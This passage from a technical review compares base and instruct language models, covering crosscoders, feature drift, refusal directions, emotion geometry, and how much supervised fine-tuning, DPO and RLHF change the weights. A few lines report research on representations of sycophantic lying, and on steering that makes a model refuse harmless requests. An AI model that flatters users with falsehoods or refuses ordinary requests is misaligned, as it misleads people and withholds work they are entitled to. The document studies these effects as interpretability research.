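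Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and miss features that are exclusive to one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that standard crosscoders favor shared features, because a shared feature reduces the error for both models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a later variant for narrow fine-tuning, still labels each feature by the relative lengths of its directions in the two models. Counts of "new" features therefore depend heavily on how the crosscoder was trained.

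The features that passed are mostly about handling a conversation. Some respond to different kinds of harmful requests, and others to false claims by the user, missing information or the requested length of a reply. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences, with an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" So tuning can add a distinction between the model's fear and other people's while leaving the representation of fear intact.

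About 40% of the instruct-only features fire mainly on the chat format's marker tokens. To test how much these tokens matter, Minder and colleagues gave the instruct model's later layers the base model's activations everywhere except at the marker tokens. This brought the output at least as close to the normal instruct model's as adding the more distinctive half of the instruct-only features to the base activations did. Adding those features had closed about 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of a reply.

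### Old features in new contexts

A feature that a crosscoder classifies as instruct-only isn't necessarily a new concept. The crosscoder uses the same activation, f_j, for both models, so if the base model has the direction but doesn't activate it on the same tokens, the crosscoder has to represent it as absent from the base model. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish new features from old ones that now fire in different contexts.

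Researchers can look for old features by training a sparse autoencoder on a base model and testing whether it can also describe the instruct version. Sparse autoencoders work like crosscoders but learn a dictionary from a single model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran this test on Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. When they replaced the instruct model's activations with the base dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text almost as well as with a dictionary trained on the instruct model itself. Transfer failed for the original Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed by an unusual amount during tuning, and for tokens with extremely large activations, which made up fewer than 1% of all tokens.

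*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Switching from web text to chat text raised the share of variance that the base dictionaries left unexplained by about 5 percentage points, and switching from the base to the instruct model added only 2 to 3 more, so most of the loss came from the change in text. But the two versions shared only 10% to 50% of their active features on the web tokens where their activations differed most. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that tuning changes when existing features fire and creates few new ones.

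One experiment examined refusal in Gemma 2 2B. From the base model's feature dictionary, it selected the 64 features that harmful requests activated most in the instruct model and, separately, the 64 they activated most in the base model. Only 5 features were in both sets. A weighted sum of the instruct set had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the instruct model's refusal direction, and adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. The weighted sum of the base set had a similarity of 0.34, and adding it almost never caused a refusal.

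The cosine of .51 is well above chance, since the best combination of 64 random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would average about .17. But it leaves about three quarters of the direction's squared length unexplained, and that part could be new. A dictionary of 65,536 features can also approximate many vectors that the base model never used as concepts. The experiment therefore shows that the base model's directions are enough to produce some refusals, but not that tuning built refusal only from them.

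### What separates the concepts that survive from those that change?

The table compares where researchers measured each concept with how much it changed.

| Concept | Where they measured it | From base to instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Stories and short passages | Nearly the same arrangement |
| Truth of simple statements | End of the statement | Nearly the same direction |
| Moral content | The text itself | Turned by about 40 degrees |
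| Character types | The reply | Nearly the same main axes |
| Sycophantic lying | The reply | Further from other falsehoods |
| Refusal | End of the prompt | Mostly different direction |
| Questions about the model's own feelings | Chat messages | New feature, or an old one in new use |

The proposal fits most of these rows. Predicting text requires some grasp of emotions, facts, morals and characters, and these concepts largely survive tuning. Refusing requests and deferring to users are things the assistant does, and both change. But the two categories overlap. People in novels and forum threads also refuse requests and flatter experts, so a base model needs those concepts too. A concept's subject therefore can't determine whether it survives. That may depend on whether the measurement captures the model reading about an act or preparing to perform it.

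Where researchers measured each concept could also explain the differences. Refusal changes most, and researchers measured it next to the marker tokens, where tuning has the most to add. Sycophantic lying suggests that location isn't the whole explanation, because Ying and colleagues averaged over the tokens of the reply. A direct test would build a refusal direction from stories in which one character turns down another's request, and a truth direction at the token just before a reply. If both directions survive tuning, the results would support the proposal, but if the truth direction changes as much as refusal does, location is the better explanation.

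A narrower version of the proposal is that tuning mainly builds new connections from existing concepts to the reply. Reblitz-Richardson's causal test on Olmo 3 partly supports it. Swapping more of the moral subspace between matched requests had a growing effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single direction for harm produced. Olmo's refusals therefore seem to use a simple representation of harm and little of the model's broader moral knowledge. However, about three quarters of what drives refusal lies outside the moral subspace, and the test doesn't identify it. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal did draw on broad moral content, so different developers' training may connect refusal to different concepts even when the base models have similar ones.

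## How much of the result is due to RLHF, and why is the change small?

The emotion studies can't show how much of the result is due to RLHF, because they compare a base model with a finished instruct model and so measure the combined effect of all the training in between. For Mistral 7B v0.3, the pair with the highest agreement, the developer doesn't document any RLHF. Studies that separate the stages suggest that supervised fine-tuning usually changes a network more than the reinforcement learning or preference tuning that follows it.

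### What each instruct model received

Jeong calls the change from base to instruct an effect of "RLHF". The developers' own reports and model cards describe quite different recipes.

| Instruct model | Documented post-training |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Fine-tuning, with no further stage specified |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B | Several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO |
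| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, then reinforcement learning with a reward model |
| Gemma 2 (all sizes) | Supervised fine-tuning, partly on a larger model's answers, then RLHF |
| Gemma 3 1B | Distillation from a larger instruct model, then reinforcement learning on human preferences, code tests and math answers |

Even developers use the term "RLHF" loosely. Meta's model cards for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 use it, but Meta's technical report on Llama 3 describes DPO, along with a reward model that picks the best of several answers for the next round of fine-tuning. People supplied the preferences, but there was no reinforcement learning in the usual sense. SmolLM2's training also had none, and its preference data relied on another language model, GPT-4, instead of people to judge the answers.

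Meta also made the Llama 3.2 3B base model by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and training what remained to imitate larger Llama models. The two models are therefore not fully independent, which probably helps explain why their emotion tables agree so well.

Gemma 2 is the best test of RLHF in the strict sense, because Google documents that it trained a reward model on human preferences and then used it for reinforcement learning. Hollowell's scores above .99 therefore show that a pipeline containing RLHF can leave the emotion geometry nearly intact, though not how much of the small change came from RLHF rather than the fine-tuning before it.

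Mistral 7B v0.3 is a much weaker test of what RLHF changes, because three descriptions of its Instruct version mention neither RLHF nor DPO. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* presents the Instruct version as a quick demonstration that the base model is easy to fine-tune, and says it has no moderation mechanisms. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3* calls it an "instruct fine-tuned version" of the base. NVIDIA's catalogue entry, *mistralai / mistral-7b-instruct-v0.3*, says the training data came from public conversation datasets.

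Mistral AI may still have used DPO for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3. In *la plateforme*, the announcement of its first paid service, the company said it had used fine-tuning and DPO to produce the instruct models it was offering. McKay's *Mistral AI Launches Platform Services with API Access* reports that one of these was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. Version 0.3 followed in May 2024, and Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2024) lists it as a minor update. Mistral AI would naturally have reused the earlier training method, but this is a guess.

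So Mistral's correlation of .985 can't support the claim that RLHF leaves emotion geometry intact. It may only show that a light round of fine-tuning does. But Qwen 2.5 went through three stages and still had a correlation of .975, while SmolLM2 went through two and had a correlation of .922. In these few pairs, the number of stages doesn't predict how much the emotion table changed.

### What the RLHF penalty limits

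RLHF includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which might seem to explain the result by itself. In its usual form, the training maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply that the model generates, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The model in training, π, assigns a probability to every possible reply, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, write it as

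KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

with the average taken over the replies of π. It is zero if both models give every reply the same probability.

The constant β sets how much reward a given departure has to earn. For each prompt, the best trade-off is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives reply A a probability of 10% and reply B 90%, and A's reward is 2 points higher. With β = 1, the probability of A rises to 45%. With β = 0.5, it rises to 86%. DPO aims at the same optimum.

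Activations don't appear in this objective. Rotating the whole residual stream and its weight matrices would change the direction of every emotion vector but not the model's behaviour, so it would incur no penalty. But a tiny change in the activations can incur a large penalty if it turns a likely "yes" into a "no".

The penalty also applies only to the prompts used in training, which are mostly requests to an assistant. Hollowell and Jeong measured emotion geometry on stories and short descriptive passages. π_ref is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, so nothing in the objective pulls the model back towards the base model.

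Removing the penalty has little effect on how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with and without it, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several replies to the same prompt. 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty, and 68.8% without it.

### Which stages change the weights?

Mukherjee and colleagues also compared public checkpoints from before and after individual training stages. They counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001.

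| Training | Model | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Several | 6–15% |
| DPO after fine-tuning | Tülu 3 8B | 81.4% |
| DPO after fine-tuning | Tülu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| Reinforcement learning from the base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |
| Preference tuning from the base | Mistral 7B v0.1 (ORPO) | 76.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 91.2% |
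| DPO on unfamiliar answers | Zephyr 7B | About 7% |

So in an ordinary pipeline, most of the weights that change do so during supervised fine-tuning. But the last two rows suggest that this depends more on the training text than on the algorithm. Supervised fine-tuning left most weights unchanged when a model learned from its own answers, and DPO changed nearly all of them when the answers were unlike the model's own.

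The next-token loss helps explain this, because it pushes the correct token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The push is 0.05 for a token given a probability of 95%, and 0.95 for one given 5%. A model's own answers consist mostly of tokens it gave a high probability, so training on them produces weaker pushes. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that training on such data is a main reason for the sparse updates. However, the table compares different models with different training lengths and settings, so it isn't a controlled test.

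Some weights that count as unchanged may have moved during training, but by too little to show in the released file. All of these models are stored in bf16, where neighbouring numbers around .02 are about .00012 apart, so rounding removes any change of less than half that.

Sparse updates can still change a model's representations. In Tülu 3 8B, DPO changed about 19% of the weights, or roughly 1.5 billion. The changes were spread fairly evenly over the layers and had 99.8% of the maximum possible rank, which means they could alter activations in almost every direction. We can't tell from the number of changed weights how large the changes were or which concepts they affected.

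Singular values give a better idea of what happened to each weight matrix. Any matrix W can be written as

W = UΣVᵀ

In the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix, UΣVᵀ, the columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the output directions, and the singular values in Σ are how much the matrix scales each input direction. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compares these before and after training. It finds that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards barely rotated the main directions or changed the singular values, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed both much more.

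One comparison in that paper is especially useful because both kinds of training started from the same model, Qwen3 14B Base, and reached similar performance in math. The larger change from supervised fine-tuning therefore can't be explained by its coming first, as it does in most pipelines, when the model has more left to learn.

*ISO* (2026) examines a longer training sequence: Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, a version fine-tuned on a reasoning model's answers, and that fine-tuned version after over 3,000 reinforcement learning updates. The fine-tuning shrank the singular values substantially. The reinforcement learning changed them by only about 0.01%, and 3% of its total weight change affected them.

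The 3% figure is close to what a small random change would give. A small change to an n × n matrix has n² independent components, but only n of them affect the singular values to a first approximation. The expected share for a random change is therefore about 1/√n, which is 2.6% for a width of 1,536. The difference in size between the two stages is better evidence that reinforcement learning changed little.

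### What changes inside the network?

Chan, Chen and colleagues (*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, 2026) developed Hierarchical Representation Similarity Analysis, which compares activations before and after a training stage at three levels. The representation level tests whether individual coordinates keep their roles. The geometry level ignores rotation and tests whether activations keep the same arrangement, both overall and among near neighbours. The function level tests whether a classifier trained on one model works on the other.

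Their main example is the same chain of three models that *ISO* examines. They ran worked solutions to competition math problems through each model and compared the activations token by token. They used news articles sorted by topic for the function-level comparison.

| Level | Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Correlation of each coordinate with itself | Weak | Considerably higher |
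| Representation | Concentration of the Procrustes map | .108 | .161 |
| Geometry, overall | Linear CKA | Drops | Stays high |
| Geometry, local | Overlap of five nearest neighbours | .052 | .455 |
| Function | Transfer of a topic classifier | Weaker | Stronger |

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the measure closest to those in the emotion studies. It subtracts each model's mean activation, tabulates the dot products between the activations for every pair of tokens, and takes the cosine between the two models' tables. Reinforcement learning left the overall arrangement of token activations nearly unchanged.

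Reinforcement learning had more effect on near neighbours. The overlap is the number of neighbours two models share divided by the number of distinct neighbours they have between them. A value of .455 corresponds to about three shared neighbours out of five, and .052 to about half a neighbour on average. Chan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning reorganizes the local geometry but not the global geometry. However, they don't report how much the neighbours change from noise. A text about one math problem contains many tokens with nearly identical activations, so a very small change could alter which ones are nearest.

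The concentration of the Procrustes map, the best rotation between two models, is harder to interpret. It is 1 if every coordinate in one model matches a single coordinate in the other, and 0 if each is spread evenly over all of them. Chan and colleagues describe the map for reinforcement learning as nearly one-to-one, but its score of .161 on math doesn't fit that description, since a random rotation in 1,536 dimensions would score about .10. The map between the same two models scores .834 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions in many subjects. The lower score on math may mean that long training changed the coordinates used for reasoning. It may also be partly an artifact, since the fit barely constrains the rotation in directions where the activations hardly vary.

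The effect of reinforcement learning is clearer in pairs with no supervised stage. When reinforcement learning on math was applied directly to the base versions of Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 1.5B, the base and trained versions had similarity scores of .992 and .948 on the math text and above .99 on MMLU-Pro. So even the individual coordinates can stay almost fixed when there is no supervised stage and the reinforcement learning is short.

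One of the extra pairs comes closer to RLHF. It starts from the Qwen 2.5 7B base and uses PPO, the algorithm that InstructGPT used, on chat data. Chan and colleagues list it with the models trained on verifiable rewards, but a program can't check most chat replies, so the reward presumably came from a reward model. The pair scores .634 on the math text and .992 on MMLU-Pro. Reinforcement learning for chat may therefore also leave the coordinates largely in place, at least on ordinary questions, but one pair isn't enough to establish this.

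Chan and colleagues then trained the models further to produce embeddings, single vectors that represent a whole text for tasks such as search. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored within 0.7 points of their starting models on three benchmarks. The base and tuned versions of Qwen3 0.6B, which Chan and colleagues use as an example of supervised tuning, differed by 12 points on the multilingual benchmark but by no more than 1 point on the other two.

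The contrast between the two kinds of training is probably smaller for ordinary instruct models. In the main example, the supervised stage taught a math model to imitate another model's long chains of reasoning, which are very different from the usual short chat answers. The "base" for the reinforcement learning was the model this stage produced, so the two stages are successive steps rather than alternatives from one starting point, as *ISO* points out about the same training sequence.

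In the fully documented OLMo models, the directions for moral content and for refusal changed mostly during supervised fine-tuning and little afterwards. OLMo and Tülu both have public checkpoints from after each training stage, but there don't appear to be any published emotion tables for them.

Reinforcement learning does not necessarily change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, supervised fine-tuning can move a model's output only a limited distance from human language, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has no such limit. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce fixed text, while a reward for correct answers is the same whether the reasoning before the answer is in English or in something unreadable. The proof covers what can happen to the output, not what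 usually happens or how the activations change. But it means that the small changes in the models measured so far aren't a general property of reinforcement learning.

### Small updates to the weights

Perhaps the emotion geometry survives because post-training doesn't change the weights enough to alter it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, produce less toxic text. The weights hardly changed, and the vectors that promoted toxic words were still there. The model had learned to shift its activations away from the regions that triggered those vectors, and Lee and colleagues could bring the toxicity back by strengthening a few of those triggers.

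If a shift of that kind were the same on every text, it would also leave the emotion similarity table unchanged, even though the model's behaviour changed.

If small updates were the whole explanation, emotion tables should change more in models whose weights changed more, and supervised fine-tuning should account for most of the difference. The original Gemma 2B provides some support for this, since tuning changed its weights unusually strongly and the base model's feature dictionary no longer fit the instruct version. But sparsity can't explain why emotion geometry survives entire pipelines that include supervised fine-tuning, because supervised fine-tuning changes 85% to 94% of the weights in the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined. The individual changes may still be small.

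The size of the update also doesn't explain why the representations of some concepts change more than others. The same training barely changes how the model represents emotions but gives it a mostly different refusal direction.

### Reuse of what pretraining built

A different explanation is that the model already has the concepts it needs, so post-training only has to change when it uses them. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a version of this, that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. To support it, they fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and got a capable assistant.

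The hypothesis predicts that a base model already has the full geometry of emotions, that emotion directions from one version work in the other, and that tuning on a small amount of data is enough to change the tone. The first two predictions have held up fairly well. For example, emotion vectors from post-trained Claude also steer the preferences of its base model.

Mukherjee and colleagues found a different sign of reuse when they repeated DPO with another random seed. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Something in the starting model evidently makes certain weights more likely to change, but this doesn't show that those weights are related to existing concepts.

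Refusal is again the main problem for the hypothesis. If tuning only selected among existing directions, the base model's refusal direction should work in the instruct model, but it mostly doesn't. The hypothesis could still be true if tuning combines old features in a new way, and the experiment with Gemma 2 2B's feature dictionary partly supports this. But unless the hypothesis limits how complicated the combination can be, it doesn't rule out much.

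### Selection of a character

The persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah is a more specific version of reuse. In this account, post-training brings out an assistant character that the base model can already represent. As Hollowell argues, this predicts that post-training leaves the emotion geometry intact.

If post-training makes one character more prominent, the emotions typical of that character should become more active across many kinds of prompts. The shifts in Claude's emotion activity fit this prediction, since they are similar on neutral and emotionally charged messages. Steering can also bring out more helpful and professional characters in base models, so something like the assistant seems to exist before post-training.

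The Gemma 2 results fit persona selection less well. Google presumably trained all three sizes towards much the same assistant, so tuning should raise and lower similar emotions in each, but the 27B model's shifts have little in common with those of the smaller models. This isn't strong evidence against persona selection, because the overlap among emotion vectors makes such comparisons imprecise, and Hollowell measured the shifts on neutral dialogues rather than on the assistant's replies. The smaller models might also have learned somewhat different characters. But persona selection could then explain any pattern of shifts, unless there is a way to identify each model's character without using the emotion vectors.

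The intact geometry of the emotion representations is even weaker evidence that RLHF changed the model's character, because the geometry would also stay intact if the model had learned only a new format and its character had not changed.

### Training pressure that falls on outputs

Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF score the text a model produces, not the arrangement of its emotion vectors. Training favors a change inside the network only if the change affects the probability of some output, so it puts little pressure on an arrangement that already supports good replies.

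If this explanation is right, the changes should be small on stories and largest where they most affect the reply: in assistant conversations, around the tokens just before an answer, and perhaps in the later layers. Several findings fit this prediction. The representation of refusal changes a great deal at the end of a prompt, features found only in the instruct model often fire on the chat format's marker tokens, and the later layers of Gemma 2 9B differ more on instructions than on web text.

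Some evidence conflicts with the prediction about later layers, however. Mukherjee and colleagues found that preference tuning and reinforcement learning updated nearly all layers to a similar degree. In Gemma 2 27B, the large difference in emotion geometry in the late layers comes mainly from the base model. The representations of "guilty" and "regretful" also shift well before the last layers, on stories that contain no request.

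Scoring only a model's outputs does not by itself keep a representation stable. Pretraining scores only next-token predictions, yet it built the entire emotion geometry from random weights. Post-training starts instead with a geometry that already works. If a developer rewarded replies that depended on a new distinction between emotions, such as treating guilt and regret as opposites, scoring outputs could change that geometry too.
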